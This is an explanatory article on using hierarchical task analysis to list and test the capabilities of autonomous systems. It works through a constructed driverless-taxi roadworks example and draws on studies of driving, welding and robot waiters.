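# Hierarchical task analysis for listing and assessing the capabilities of an autonomous system

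## What hierarchical task analysis is and why autonomous systems need it

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is a method for finding out what a job consists of. The analyst states the goal of the job, divides it into sub-goals, writes a rule for when to pursue each one, and keeps dividing until the pieces are small enough for the analyst's purpose. Psychologists at the University of Hull developed the method in the 1960s to study the people who ran industrial plants. Safety engineers now also use it, and methods derived from it, to list what a robot, a driverless car or an uncrewed ship must be able to do, and to examine how each of these capabilities could fail.

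Such a list is hard to get from the people who do the job now. A taxi firm's handbook covers fares, traffic law and vehicle checks, but probably not how to tell that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Waiters steer round handbags on the floor, and ship's officers notice when a fishing boat is behaving oddly, but few of them would think to mention it. People are not even aware of some of the knowledge they use. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, recalls a case in which skilled operators could not say which cues they used to reach an important decision. An experiment that blocked certain sources of information showed that the operator was unknowingly relying on the sound of the machinery, not the look of the product. An engineer who automated that job from interviews alone could easily have fitted a camera but no microphone.

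Gaps in the written description of a job do little damage when a person does the job, because the person fills them. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, treat this as the main difference between conventional and autonomous systems. In a conventional system, engineers trust a human to oversee the operation and react safely to surprises. Without that human, they have to understand the dangerous situations before the machine starts work. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that operating situations nobody has identified may be hazardous, but no one assesses them, so no one puts any protection in place. Similarly, if a capability is missing from the list, no one assesses it or protects against its hazards.

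In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. A manufacturer probably can't do that without first writing down what a competent driver does.

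### Origins in the control room

In the 1950s, automation was making industrial work less physically and more mentally demanding. Analysts still usually relied on motion study, which Frank Gilbreth had introduced half a century earlier and which broke manual work into movements. This suited repetitive jobs. But an operator in a steelworks or a petrochemical plant might watch instruments for an hour, make one adjustment, and on another day get the same result with a different adjustment. A record of the operator's movements would miss nearly everything that made them good or bad at the job.

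John Annett and K. D. Duncan published their alternative in 1967. It was originally used to determine what training people needed (Stanton, 2006, *Hierarchical task analysis*). Annett and Duncan began with goals, each stated as a condition of the plant (for example, the temperature is back within limits), and only then looked at the actions that might achieve them.

Hierarchical task analysis takes its basic unit, the operation, from work by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who in 1960 described purposeful behaviour as nested feedback loops. In their example, a person hammering a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood, hits it if it is not, and repeats this until it is. That loop can sit inside a larger one, such as putting up a shelf. An operation consists of a goal, the input that activates it, the action, and the feedback that shows success. Annett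 thinks that analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback, perhaps because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x". For example, replacing "change lane" with "be wholly inside the open lane" gives a driver, or a computer, a way to check that the manoeuvre is over.

The other idea came from Alphonse Chapanis, who in 1951 analysed how errors add up in a system made of people and machines. If the errors of the parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the whole system's error is the sum of their variances:

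σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + σ²(3) + …

The largest error dominates the total because the standard deviations are squared before they are added. Suppose, with invented figures, that three parts have errors with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 2 units. The total variance is 100 + 9 + 4 = 113, which gives a standard deviation of about 10.6. Eliminating both of the smaller errors reduces this only to 10, while halving the largest reduces it to about 6.2. It therefore makes sense to search a job for its few big sources of error. A hierarchy of goals shortens the search because the analyst can stop examining a branch once failure there no longer matters much. Annett and Duncan made this idea into a rule for when to stop. Variances add this way only if the errors are independent, and for a vehicle on the road they often are not. Fog, for example, can hide both the traffic cones and the man standing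 behind them.

HTA also keeps a distinction between describing a task and analysing it. The distinction comes from R. B. Miller, who studied military tasks earlier and was not a co-author of the feedback theory. Describing a task means listing what happens, while analysing it means looking for where performance fails and proposing a remedy. Safety engineers need analysis, which is one reason a method built for training can be useful to them.

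### Task, goal, function and capability

Engineers use these four words loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Boiling water for tea is enough to separate them.

A goal is a state of affairs, such as having boiling water in the pot. A task is the work that somebody or something must do to achieve it. A function is what a particular device does. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) explains that hazard analysts generally model functions as processes that turn inputs into outputs. An electric kettle, for example, takes in cold water and current and gives out hot water. A capability is something the system must be able to do, to a stated standard and under stated conditions, whatever component does it. For example, the system might have to bring a litre of tap water to the boil within six minutes and stop heating within ten seconds of boiling. A kettle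 with a jammed switch still heats water but has lost that capability. The capability can also come from several parts working together, as when an attentive cook uses a pan on a hob, even though the pan has no switch-off function.

The method can be applied to machines as well as people because it does not depend on who or what does the work. Annett recognised that an operation, in his sense, is essentially a function and applies equally to a human or a machine operator. Osborne and Hawkins define the autonomous capabilities of a system slightly differently, as the functions and tasks that it can undertake autonomously. For a machine that does not exist yet, "must" is safer than "can", because a list of what the design can already do will not show what it lacks. They also find the car industry's levels of automation too coarse to define what a specific vehicle can do. A level indicates roughly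 how much of the driving the car takes over, but not whether it can handle roadworks.

*Body of Knowledge definitions*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, gives a kettle that turns itself off when the water boils as an example of an automatic device rather than an autonomous one. The Centre reserves "autonomous" for systems that make decisions free from human control, where people would otherwise have used intelligence and an understanding of the situation to make them. It admits that the line is not sharp. Open surroundings, a very large range of options and real uncertainty about what is going on all make a system more likely to count as autonomous.

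Much of the disagreement about capabilities concerns the "stated standard" in their definition. Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose how safe a self-driving car should be from three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. One proposal is to judge the vehicle in specific scenarios instead of on its overall average, which would help prevent excellent motorway driving from offsetting danger to cyclists. Judging by scenario requires a list of capabilities with a standard for each, which makes an analysis like HTA more necessary.

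### Hazard, safety requirement and operational design domain

An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A driverless taxi with a passenger in the back comes to roadworks on a two-way street. Cones close the taxi's lane, and a temporary sign lowers the speed limit. A worker with a stop/go board lets traffic from each direction take turns using the one open lane.

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy defines it more narrowly as a condition that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions, and has a separate entry for behaviour that may produce such a condition. In the constructed case, the taxi creates a hazard when it enters the open lane while the board shows "stop", even if the lane is empty and no one is hurt. This can happen with every sensor and motor working as its maker intended, if the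 software treats the worker as an ordinary pedestrian.

A safety requirement describes a property or behaviour that the system needs in order to be safe. For example, the taxi shall stop before the first cone whenever the board shows "stop". Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to write such requirements first for the behaviour of the whole vehicle, as seen from outside, and to derive requirements for the brakes or the cameras later, once there is a design. A requirement of this kind implies capabilities, since the taxi must be able to find the board, read it and stop in the distance available. The lists of safety requirements and capabilities overlap only partly, because a capability such as finding the passenger's address has little to do with safety.

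The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers intend an automated system to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft of the new UN rules requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. Hawkins and colleagues prefer the term "operational domain model" because their guidance also covers office robots and insulin pumps. They point out that the model needs detail, because one that lists only "doors" does not distinguish translucent doors, which some sensors cannot detect.

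The term ODD is used often, but its definitions differ. Osborne and Hawkins collected six for automated vehicles. One covers everything that an automotive system can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only the domain over which the vehicle can operate safely. If the ODD is by definition the region where the taxi is safe, then roadworks that it cannot handle fall outside the ODD, and the missing capability drops off the list even though the roadworks are still there. If the ODD instead states the intended conditions, whether or not the vehicle can yet cope with them, the missing capability stays on the list.

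### From training people to specifying machines

How much detail an analyst has to write down depends on the learner. Annett observes that a training programme for complete novices may require far more detail than a study of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. Someone teaching a licensed driver about roadworks can just say "obey the worker's board", because the driver already knows what a road worker looks like and that a raised hand can replace the board. A machine has only the knowledge that its developers built in or its training data supplied. Developers of a learned system may not know whether it has picked up these things until they test for them, and they will test only for what the analysis lists.

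Hierarchical task analysis starts from goals, which is an advantage for autonomous systems. A list of a human driver's actions would include looking over the shoulder, which is meaningless for a car with sensors on every side. The goal of that action, knowing that the next lane is clear, still applies to the car.

Dogramadzi and colleagues used the method in this way at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory for a proposed robot waiter. They wanted to look for hazards before anyone had built the robot, which required at least an abstract model of what it would do. HTA supplied the task part of the model. The top item was to deliver an ordered drink to a customer. Below it came waiting and scanning the room, taking the order, fetching the drink from the bar, delivering it, and asking whether everything was satisfactory. The team added some ways service can go wrong, such as a customer leaving before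 the drink arrives. They also specified that a bartender, human or artificial, would prepare the drinks, not the robot waiter. They later realised that a robot also needs many abilities unrelated to serving drinks.

Some jobs may not need this much analysis. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* suggests that structured brainstorming or checklists are often enough where a machine replaces a person in well-understood tasks, particularly in a closed environment. A public street is not a closed environment, and the anecdote about the machinery noise is a reason for some caution in calling a task well understood.

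Safety analysts need to know a system's tasks before they can assess failures of its components. Osborne and Hawkins give the example of an airport shuttle whose front-mounted lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) fails. Analysts cannot judge how serious the failure is without knowing what the shuttle will be doing at the time, what it will encounter, and in what situations. They also cannot assume that a remedy for one vehicle will work for another with different capabilities. For a car that runs into emergency roadworks on a highway, Hawkins and colleagues offer three strategies: continue autonomously at a lower speed, keep only the lane-keeping autonomous and hand the rest to the driver, or combine the two. The constructed taxi has no driver, so it can use only the first strategy, which is acceptable only if the taxi can do everything needed to get through the roadworks.

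A list of an autonomous system's capabilities has to be specific enough to test. Official documents mostly stop at headings. A paper that NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, submitted in October to a UN session on automated driving includes "Work Zone Operations" among its potential chapters, next to one on system capabilities and behavioural competencies. A heading like that names a subject to cover, but no one can test it. For every goal, Annett has analysts ask what objective evidence will show that the system has attained it and what the consequences are if it does not. If the people responsible cannot answer, he takes it as a sign that they are unclear about what the system is for. A safety analyst also has to ask how the failure could happen.

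In the constructed example, "Pass the roadworks safely" is too broad for any of these questions to be answered, because the taxi could fail in dozens of ways with quite different results. "Stop before the first cone when the worker's board shows 'stop'" is specific enough. The taxi might overlook the board, misread it or brake too late, and could then hit the worker or collide head-on with an oncoming car. To test this, a team on a closed track can turn the board at measured distances, by day and at night, in rain and in low sun, and record where the taxi stops.

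## How a goal is divided into sub-goals and plans

Annett sets out hierarchical task analysis in seven steps. The analyst first decides what to divide and why, does most of the dividing in step 4, and then checks the result and uses it. In the constructed example, a single analyst works through the steps for the company developing the driverless taxi.

### The seven steps

1. Decide the purpose of the analysis. The analyst starts with a problem that somebody wants solved, such as frequent errors on a production line or the design of a machine that does not exist yet, and ends with a written purpose. It affects everything that follows, including which data to collect and how much detail to record. Beginners tend to confuse it with the goal of the task. Adams, Rogers and Fisk, in *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis*, use a tractor to separate them: the goal of the task is to operate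 the tractor, while the purpose of the analysis might be to make it safer. For the constructed taxi, the goal is to pass the roadworks. The purpose is to list what the taxi must be able to do, so that engineers can examine how each item could fail.

2. Agree on goals and measures. The analyst takes the purpose to the people with a stake in the task, who may be designers, managers, instructors or operators, and comes away with a goal they all accept and a way to measure it. Annett warns against measuring behaviour (do operators use the approved method?) when the outcome is what counts (how many faulty products leave the line?). Stakeholders can also want subtly different things. The taxi firm's fleet manager may see turning round at the cones as a failure, and its safety engineer may see it as a success. The analyst can help them settle this but should not impose an answer. Suppose they agree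 that the taxi succeeds if it ends up driving normally again, beyond the works or on another route, without having entered closed space or hit anything.

3. Choose sources of information. With the goal agreed, the analyst draws up a list of sources and a way of getting data from each. Annett often begins with interviews of experts, provided they concentrate on goals and failures. Direct observation can confirm what the experts report, but it yields little about rare events, and those may be the critical ones. When no one has built the machine yet, the analyst has to rely on records from comparable systems and on asking the designers "what if" questions. Acting can also help. Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction*, wanted to model a robot on pharmacists selling emergency contraception, but privacy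 and the law made filming in a real pharmacy difficult. They had two pharmacists each serve three role-playing customers in a laboratory, where the researchers could also vary which pill the customer needed. The constructed taxi's analyst uses a manual of temporary road signs, the specification of a data feed on road closures, and the designers' answers.

4. Collect the data and draft the tree. The data go in, and a table or diagram of operations and plans comes out. Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should, and to estimate how likely and how costly each failure would be. Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty (2013), in *Human factors methods*, draw the drafting as a loop. The analyst states the overall goal, lists the operations under it, writes the plan that connects them, and checks whether this adequately redescribes the goal. If it does not, the analyst revises it.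 If it does, the analyst takes the operations one at a time and either divides each in the same way or stops there.

5. Check the draft with the stakeholders. They confirm it or send the analyst back to step 4. People sometimes change their minds at this stage, because thinking through the task makes them realise that something they have never known to happen could happen.

6. Pick out the significant operations. From the corrected tree the analyst makes a shortlist of operations whose failure would be too likely or too costly to accept. Operations with complicated plans or a heavy workload also belong on it, as do those that depend on teamwork or specialist knowledge.

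7. Form hypotheses and test them. For each operation on the shortlist, the analyst proposes a cause of failure and a remedy, and then tries the remedy out. Annett is explicit that the method contains no catalogue of causes or remedies. The analyst has to bring those from elsewhere, which is why safety engineers combine HTA with other techniques.

Annett allows analysts to shorten the procedure but expects the reliability and validity of the result to be roughly proportional to their effort.

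### Operations and goal states

The input and feedback of an operation both test for a gap between the present state and the goal. The input shows that there is a gap, the action reduces it, and the feedback shows that it has closed. Annett describes the action formally as a transformation rule, which specifies how the system responds to an error of a given size and direction. Sometimes an equation can express the rule.

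Take the constructed taxi's speed. Suppose it enters a 30 km/h limit at 50 km/h, and its rule is to brake at 0.1 m/s² for every km/h above the limit. It starts by braking at 2 m/s², eases to 1 m/s² at 40 km/h, and keeps easing off as the gap shrinks. The excess speed after *t* seconds is

20 × e^(−0.36*t*) km/h

which never quite reaches zero. If the goal is "exactly 30 km/h", the feedback never arrives. If the goal is "within 1 km/h of the limit", it arrives after about 8.3 seconds, by which time the taxi has covered about 84 metres. The analyst therefore has to write down a tolerance, and the taxi has to start braking well before the sign. Wingren and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the hammer and nail: how flush does a flush nail have to be?

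Actions vary from day to day even when the goal stays the same, so a list of actions describes only the day it was recorded. Suppose the constructed taxi's analyst rides with a human driver and returns with this list: look at the signs, check the mirror, brake, steer right, drive past the cones, accelerate. The list accurately records one trip, but it has no goals, so nobody can tell from it when a step is finished or whether the step succeeded. Adams and colleagues recommend asking "why" to make sure that an analysis has the right goal. Asking "why" of each action in this list supplies most of the missing goals.

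| What the driver did (constructed example) | Why | Goal state |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the signs | To find out whether the road was open | The taxi has a status for the road ahead: open, closed or unclear |
| Checked the mirror and steered right | To get round the cones safely | The taxi is on a continuous path through open space |
| Braked | To obey the temporary limit | Speed is within 1 km/h of the limit |
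| Accelerated | The works were over | The normal route and speed limit apply again |

The repair is still incomplete. The road was open that day, so the driver took no action to deal with a closed road, and there is nothing to ask "why" about. The goal of dealing with a closed road has to come from a "what if" question.

Annett distinguishes two ways of dividing a goal. If the goal has several criteria, such as arriving somewhere with minimum effort and no injury, the analyst can list them. Otherwise, the analyst can look for the sub-goals that lead to it. The analyst needs both methods for the taxi, because "without having entered closed space" is a criterion that applies throughout, while finding out whether the road is open is a sub-goal.

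*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, such as reaching a destination, from invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which a system must satisfy continuously. Feedback cannot end the operation for an invariant goal, because a speed that is correct now may be wrong in two seconds. So the plan has to specify when to start and stop pursuing the goal.

### Plans

A plan is the rule for when to pursue each sub-goal. Huddlestone and Stanton (2016), in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, analyse an airliner taxiing from the runway to the gate, a task that contains every common kind of plan. Annett and his co-workers used short symbols for four of these kinds.

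| Kind of plan | Symbol | Example from the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | > | Get the clearance route, then find it on the airport chart |
| Conditional choice | / | Speed up if too slow, slow down if too fast, hold the speed if it is right |
| Parallel pursuit | + | Follow the route to the gate while doing the after-landing checks |
| Any order | : | Turn off the weather radar and raise the flaps |
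| Repetition | none | Taxi to the next turning point and turn, until on the heading for the gate |

Most real plans mix these. At the top level, the crew get the route, find it on the chart, follow it while doing the checks, and then park.

The kind of plan determines which goals are active. In a sequence, each goal becomes active when the crew have reached the one before. In parallel pursuit, two or more goals are active together. In a choice, only the selected goal becomes active, and the others stay latent, meaning the system would pursue them only if conditions changed. Latent goals matter a great deal for a list of capabilities because recordings of the system may not show them. If a taxi meets only open roads for a month, it never has to turn back, and an analyst could not tell from that month's recordings that it needs to be able to.

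Different types of plan fail in different ways. Annett points out that people forget steps in long sequences. When a plan involves a choice, they may use the wrong rule, apply the right rule to the wrong object, or follow a rule that was never adequate. When they pursue several goals at once, they can become distracted or overloaded. A computer is unlikely to skip a step in a long sequence, but it can apply the right rule to the wrong object, as when a self-driving car obeys a speed limit sign meant for a side road.

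### The roadworks tree

The overall goal of an HTA is always numbered 0. The tasks directly below it are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tasks under 2 are 2.1 and 2.2, and each further digit marks another level. Tasks are numbered in the order the analyst describes them, not necessarily the order in which they are done. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which task 3 is to complete the till operations at the end of the shift and task 4 is to clean the conveyor, which the cashier does whenever something spills.

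Here is the analyst's draft for the constructed taxi:

```
0  Pass roadworks
   |
   +-- 1  Detect a changed road layout
   |
   +-- 2  Establish whether the road ahead is open
   |      |
   |      +-- 2.1  Read signs, signals and barriers
   |      +-- 2.2  Compare with map and closure data
   |
   +-- 3  Choose a path
   |
   +-- 4  Control speed and position
   |
   +-- 5  Stop or turn back if the road is closed
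   |
   +-- 6  Resume normal driving
```

The top level has six tasks, which is within the range of three to eight that Adams and colleagues draw from the literature. Task 2 has only two subtasks, but the range is a rule of thumb, and the standard analysis of hammering a nail also has two, steadying the nail and then hammering it.

The tree needs plans before anyone can use it. Suppose the analyst's first attempt at plan 0 reads: "Do 4 throughout. Do 1, then 2. If the road is open, do 3. If it is closed, do 5. Then do 6." The road must be either open or closed, but the taxi may be unable to tell which, because a sheet of plastic covers half the sign or the wind has knocked over the cones. The plan then provides no next task. A human driver would slow down and look again, but what the software does depends on how a programmer happened to write the choice. When the taxi cannot read the sign,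 it will drive into the works if the code is "If closed, stop; otherwise go", and block the street if the code is "If open, go; otherwise stop".

In a naval analysis that Annett describes, a warship's team has a sonar contact that may be a submarine and checks the chart for a rock, wreck or pipeline in the same place. If the chart shows nothing there, they respond to the contact as a threat. If the information is inconsistent, they investigate further. The printed plan has no branch for when the chart does show a wreck, presumably because any sonar operator would know to drop the contact, but a machine would need that branch. Huddlestone and Stanton recommend writing "no action" wherever that is the right response, as with windscreen wipers when it is not raining.

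The repaired plan 0 for the constructed taxi is longer:

- Do 1 and 4 throughout.
- When 1 finds a changed layout, do 2.
- If 2 gives "open", do 3. Repeat 2 whenever new signs, signals or barriers come into view.
- If 2 gives "closed", do 5.
- If 2 gives "unclear", slow down and repeat 2. If the result is still "unclear" at the last point from which the taxi can stop before the first cone, do 5.
- While stopped, repeat 2. If it gives "open", do 3. If it has not done so after three minutes, turn back.
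- Once past the last cone, or on another route after turning back, do 6. Then exit.

Annett's symbols would shorten this to something like 1 + 4 + (2 > 3/5 > 6), but that omits the conditions the repair added. Long plans in words also have a drawback, since Wingren and colleagues found that HTA becomes cumbersome and cluttered when many goals run in parallel or depend on conditions. They would like a method that handles such goals better. Huddlestone and Stanton put each condition in a rounded box directly above the task it governs, so that readers need not remember a plan while searching for the tasks it mentions. They base their argument for this on a theory of how people process information and have not tested whether readers make fewer mistakes.

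Task 2 needs a plan too, because its two sub-tasks can disagree. *WZPlanner* (2026) describes work zones in which lanes shift, shoulders become travel lanes and detours appear that are not on any map. Temporary speed limits rarely make it into digital maps either, and the displays that show them vary widely in appearance, according to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026). If plan 2 required the map to agree with the signs, nearly every set of roadworks would therefore come out as "unclear". Closure data can be more useful. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, mention a US data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that transmits the status of individual lanes, such as "closed" or "shift-left". A sensible plan 2 for the constructed taxi would treat the sources unequally:

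- Do 2.1, then 2.2.
- If the signs, signals and barriers show that the road is closed, the result is "closed", whatever the data show.
- If they show an open lane and no current closure notice contradicts them, the result is "open".
- In every other case, the result is "unclear".

An old map that shows an open road counts for nothing here, since it would show the same thing if the road were closed.

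A diagram makes the structure of a task easy to see, while a table takes less space and has room for notes, so analysts typically produce both. The usual table has a column showing whether the analyst has divided each task further. In diagrams, a line under a box conventionally marks a lowest-level task. Huddlestone and Stanton found an analysis of a Boeing 737's descent with 47 such lines on two pages and no box without one, so the lines added little information. The table below adds a column for goal states, because a label such as "Choose a path" is used for both the goal and the action and does not fully describe either.

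| Task (constructed example) | Goal state | Divided further? | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Pass roadworks | The taxi is driving normally again, beyond the works or on another route, and has not entered closed space or hit anything | Yes | Plan 0 |
| 1 Detect a changed road layout | The taxi has registered any change early enough to stop | No | Runs throughout |
| 2 Establish whether the road ahead is open | The taxi has a status for the road ahead: open, closed or unclear | Yes | Plan 2 |
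| 2.1 Read signs, signals and barriers | Every device in view has a meaning and a lane | No | Covers, dirt and low sun can hide devices |
| 2.2 Compare with map and closure data | The taxi has registered every conflict between the devices and the data | No | Notices may be out of date |
| 3 Choose a path | The taxi has one continuous path through open space | No | Only after "open" |
| 4 Control speed and position | Speed and position stay within tolerance of the current target | No | Runs throughout |
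| 5 Stop or turn back if the road is closed | The taxi is standing before the first cone or driving away from the works | No | Latent on most trips |
| 6 Resume normal driving | The normal route and speed limit are the target again | No | Also follows turning back |

Every row can be written out as a full operation, with an input, an action and feedback. For 2.1, the input is a report from task 1 that the layout has changed, and the current camera and lidar view. The action is to find each sign, signal, cone and barrier, read it, and work out which lane it applies to. The feedback is that every device in view has a meaning and a lane, and that these stay the same between images as the taxi approaches. If they keep changing, the reading is "unclear".

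The feedback must also arrive in time. If the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, needs one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², it covers 14 metres before it starts to brake and another 32 while braking to a stop. A reading that arrives less than 46 metres before the first cone is therefore too late, even if it is correct. An analyst who had written only "read the signs" would probably have missed this requirement.

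### Checking for overlaps and gaps

Annett's logical check for any division is that the sub-tasks must not overlap and must together completely define the task above them. In practice, the analyst can apply this check by looking for counterexamples. There is a gap if the taxi could reach every sub-goal the plan calls for and still not reach the goal above, and an overlap if a piece of work could belong to two sub-tasks.

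Checking task 2 for gaps shows why the plan matters. The taxi could read every sign correctly and register every conflict with the data, and still fail to determine whether the road is open, because Plan 2, rather than 2.1 or 2.2, settles the conflicts. The sub-tasks and the plan must therefore cover the parent task together, and an analysis without plans cannot pass the check. Huddlestone and Stanton report that analysts often leave plans out.

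Adams and colleagues noticed that tasks tend to come in symmetrical pairs, which gives another way to find gaps: "open lid" suggests "close lid". In the constructed example, a taxi that switches to special behaviour at the first cone has to switch back later. Without task 6, it might keep driving at 30 km/h through the rest of the city.

The draft also seems to contain an overlap, because task 4 is controlling speed and task 5 includes stopping, which is a way of controlling speed. If both tasks contain braking, two teams may each build it, with different limits, or each may leave it to the other. The analyst can fix this by having task 5 set the target, such as a stopping point two metres before the first cone, and task 4 do the braking. Tasks 3 and 6 also pass their targets to task 4. Two tasks can use the same equipment without overlapping. For example, task 1 may well consult the map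 that 2.2 uses, but it only needs to find that something has changed.

Sometimes the same work recurs. In the full Boeing 737 analysis, the pilots throttle back five times and lower the flaps five times, with only the speed or the flap setting changing. Writing out these steps took 35 boxes, of which seven contained new information. Repetition also makes mistakes more likely, because someone who corrects one copy may forget the other four. Huddlestone and Stanton borrow a solution from programming, where a subroutine is written once and used in many places. The analyst describes "throttle back to the required speed" once, numbers it R1, and refers to R1 wherever it is needed, with the speed filled in. In the constructed taxi example, "slow to the target speed" would be an obvious candidate for this treatment if the analyst ever divides task 4.

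Tasks 2 and 3 appear to be separate, although this is less obvious because someone who knows which lane is closed might be expected to know where to drive. Some evidence comes from SAGE, a system that Liu and colleagues built to predict a vehicle's path through roadworks from a camera image. SAGE includes a vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and answers in text. The model identifies which side of the road the works occupy and then draws a path. When it named a side, it was right 92.7% of the time, but 2.25% of the paths it drew would have ended on the side to avoid if driven directly. A model can therefore interpret the scene correctly and still choose a bad path, and an analyst who merged the two tasks could not record that failure separately.

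Task 3 may itself need dividing into generating paths and selecting one, because improving the generator would not fix errors in selection. Before the vision-language model has any influence, SAGE generates 120 candidate paths and ranks them by their geometry. Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,306 recorded episodes from real roadworks. In 87% of them, at least one candidate was within 10 pixels, on average, of the path the human driver had taken. But 53% of the ranker's error came from not picking the best available candidate.

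SAGE is also a useful test of the plan because it always returns a path. If the chosen path appears to break a rule and no acceptable replacement exists, the system keeps the path and records the violation as unresolved. That is reasonable for a path predictor, but a vehicle that relied on SAGE alone would have no way to reach task 5. Another part of the vehicle has to decide when to stop, and the analyst can see this need in plan 0.

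Liu and colleagues also cite a recall by the driverless-car company Waymo in June 2026, after its vehicles drove past closure signs or between cones into construction closures. Although these failures would look the same to a bystander, they could belong to different parts of the constructed tree: 2.1 if the car did not read the sign, plan 0 if it read the sign and carried on, or task 3 if it chose a path between the cones.

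## How a list of tasks becomes a list of machine capabilities

A driving instructor could use the constructed roadworks tree as it stands, because instructors know how to teach the reading of signs, signals and barriers (task 2.1) and most pupils can already do some of it. An engineer can't build or test anything from the tree yet, because it leaves out every step between light reaching a camera and the taxi identifying what each sign means. The published task trees of human driving have the same gap, but they are still a sensible place to start because they already list well over a thousand things that drivers do.

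### Task trees of driving

Around 1970, more than 13,000 American high schools taught driving to nearly two million students a year. Researchers struggled to judge whether the courses worked because nobody had written down what good driving was. McKnight and Adams (1970) wrote such a description for the US Department of Transportation in *Driver Education Task Analysis*.

The analysts decided against dividing driving into tasks from the top down. Except when setting off and parking, drivers respond to situations that arise in no fixed order, and many of their responses, such as dimming the headlights for an oncoming car, are not part of any larger task. The analysts also decided against watching drivers, because observers would have spent most of their time on a few repetitive actions, missed rare but critical ones, and recorded bad habits along with good ones. Nor could observers have seen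 how drivers perceive and think.

The analysts began by searching some 600 publications and films for features of roads, vehicles, traffic, weather and drivers that might require a response. They listed nearly 1,300 and merged similar ones to leave about 1,000. They asked what each feature required of the driver, and then did the same for combinations, because a snow-covered hill, for example, requires something that neither a hill nor snow requires alone. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, so they compared broad categories first and looked at individual features only where a combination seemed likely to matter. They stopped at four features at a time because larger combinations were too specific and improbable. The analysis produced more than 1,500 behaviours.

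McKnight and Adams only then arranged the behaviours in a hierarchy. On-road behaviour has three parts: basic control of the car, things the driver does continuously or periodically, and responses to situations, sorted by whether the situation arises from traffic, the road, the surroundings or the car itself. Off-road behaviour covers preparation, maintenance and legal duties. They meant the arrangement to help readers find things and did not claim that it reflected the real structure of driving. An analyst therefore cannot apply Annett's check that the sub-tasks completely define the task above them to "night driving", because the behaviours listed under it do not combine to achieve a goal.

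Walker, Stanton and Young wrote in *Hierarchical task analysis of driving* (2001) that the 1970 analysis was still the only systematic and exhaustive analysis of driving that researchers cited. They thought that its purpose, driver education, severely limited its use in research, and proposed a new analysis. The version that Walker and Stanton later published with Paul Salmon, as an appendix to a book, has more than 1,600 lowest-level tasks, which is close to the 1970 total. Both totals depend on how finely the analysts chose to divide the tasks, so the similarity doesn't show that driving has about 1,600 parts.

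### What the trees leave to the driver

McKnight and Adams wrote for beginners, so they preferred "looks in rearview mirror" to "checks traffic behind". The vaguer wording is more useful for a machine, so an engineer who starts from their list has to work out the goals behind many of the actions.

The engineer also has to add numerical values to the task descriptions. McKnight and Adams looked for values such as following distances and rates of acceleration but found them for only a small fraction of the behaviours. The driving teachers who reviewed the drafts strongly opposed including even those. They felt able to judge acceptable driving without figures, and believed their judgement would suit each situation better than a single arbitrary number. The values ended up in supporting notes. A computer has no such judgement, and a test team cannot measure whether a vehicle "keeps a safe distance"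 without a figure for that distance.

The largest omission is perception. "Stopping for a pedestrian" assumes that the driver can recognise one. A seventeen-year-old learner has had years of practice at recognising children, even in fancy dress or with only their legs visible beneath a parked van, and expects a child chasing a ball to keep running. Instructors don't teach these skills, so a driving syllabus doesn't need to list them.

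Caird-Daley, Fletcher and Baker (2013), in *Automating Human Skills*, tried to draw out the knowledge used in a manual job before a machine takes it over. They studied a welding task that lasts five to ten minutes and occupies both hands and a foot. Two welders with at least ten years' experience demonstrated it, answered questions and taught it to novices. The researchers used HTA to break the task into steps such as "control the movement of the torch", and an ordinary task tree might well have ended there. They then described each step under ten further headings, including cues, decisions, actions, critical values and likely errors.

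The welder uses three senses to control the torch. He or she looks to see whether the pool of molten metal lies in the right plane, feels through the filler rod how tacky it is, and listens for a faint hiss, which means that the electrode is too high. The correct height is 2 mm, but it varies with the metal and its thickness. Having to teach novices helped, because explaining the work made the experts think about what they were doing. But the study had only two main experts, and the steps that relied most on tacit skill, which are the ones an engineer most needs described, were still hard to describe fully.

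### From a task to the capabilities behind it

The same approach works for driving. For each task, the analyst asks what the system must sense, understand, decide and do, to what standard, and in which conditions. The answers below cover one part of task 2.1, reading the worker's board. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Answer for the worker's board (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| What must the taxi sense? | The face of the board and its distance, from 74 m before the first cone |
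| What must it understand? | That the holder is a road worker, what the board shows, and which lane it governs |
| What must it decide? | Whether the reading has been steady for long enough to rely on |
| What must it do? | Report a meaning and a lane, or report that it has neither |
| To what standard? | It reads "stop" as "go" at most once in 10,000 approaches |
| In which conditions? | Up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain and low sun, with the board partly turned away |

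The "understand" row usually needs the most work. For example, "recognise a road worker" is a capability with its own standard and conditions, but a task tree written for people would never include it.

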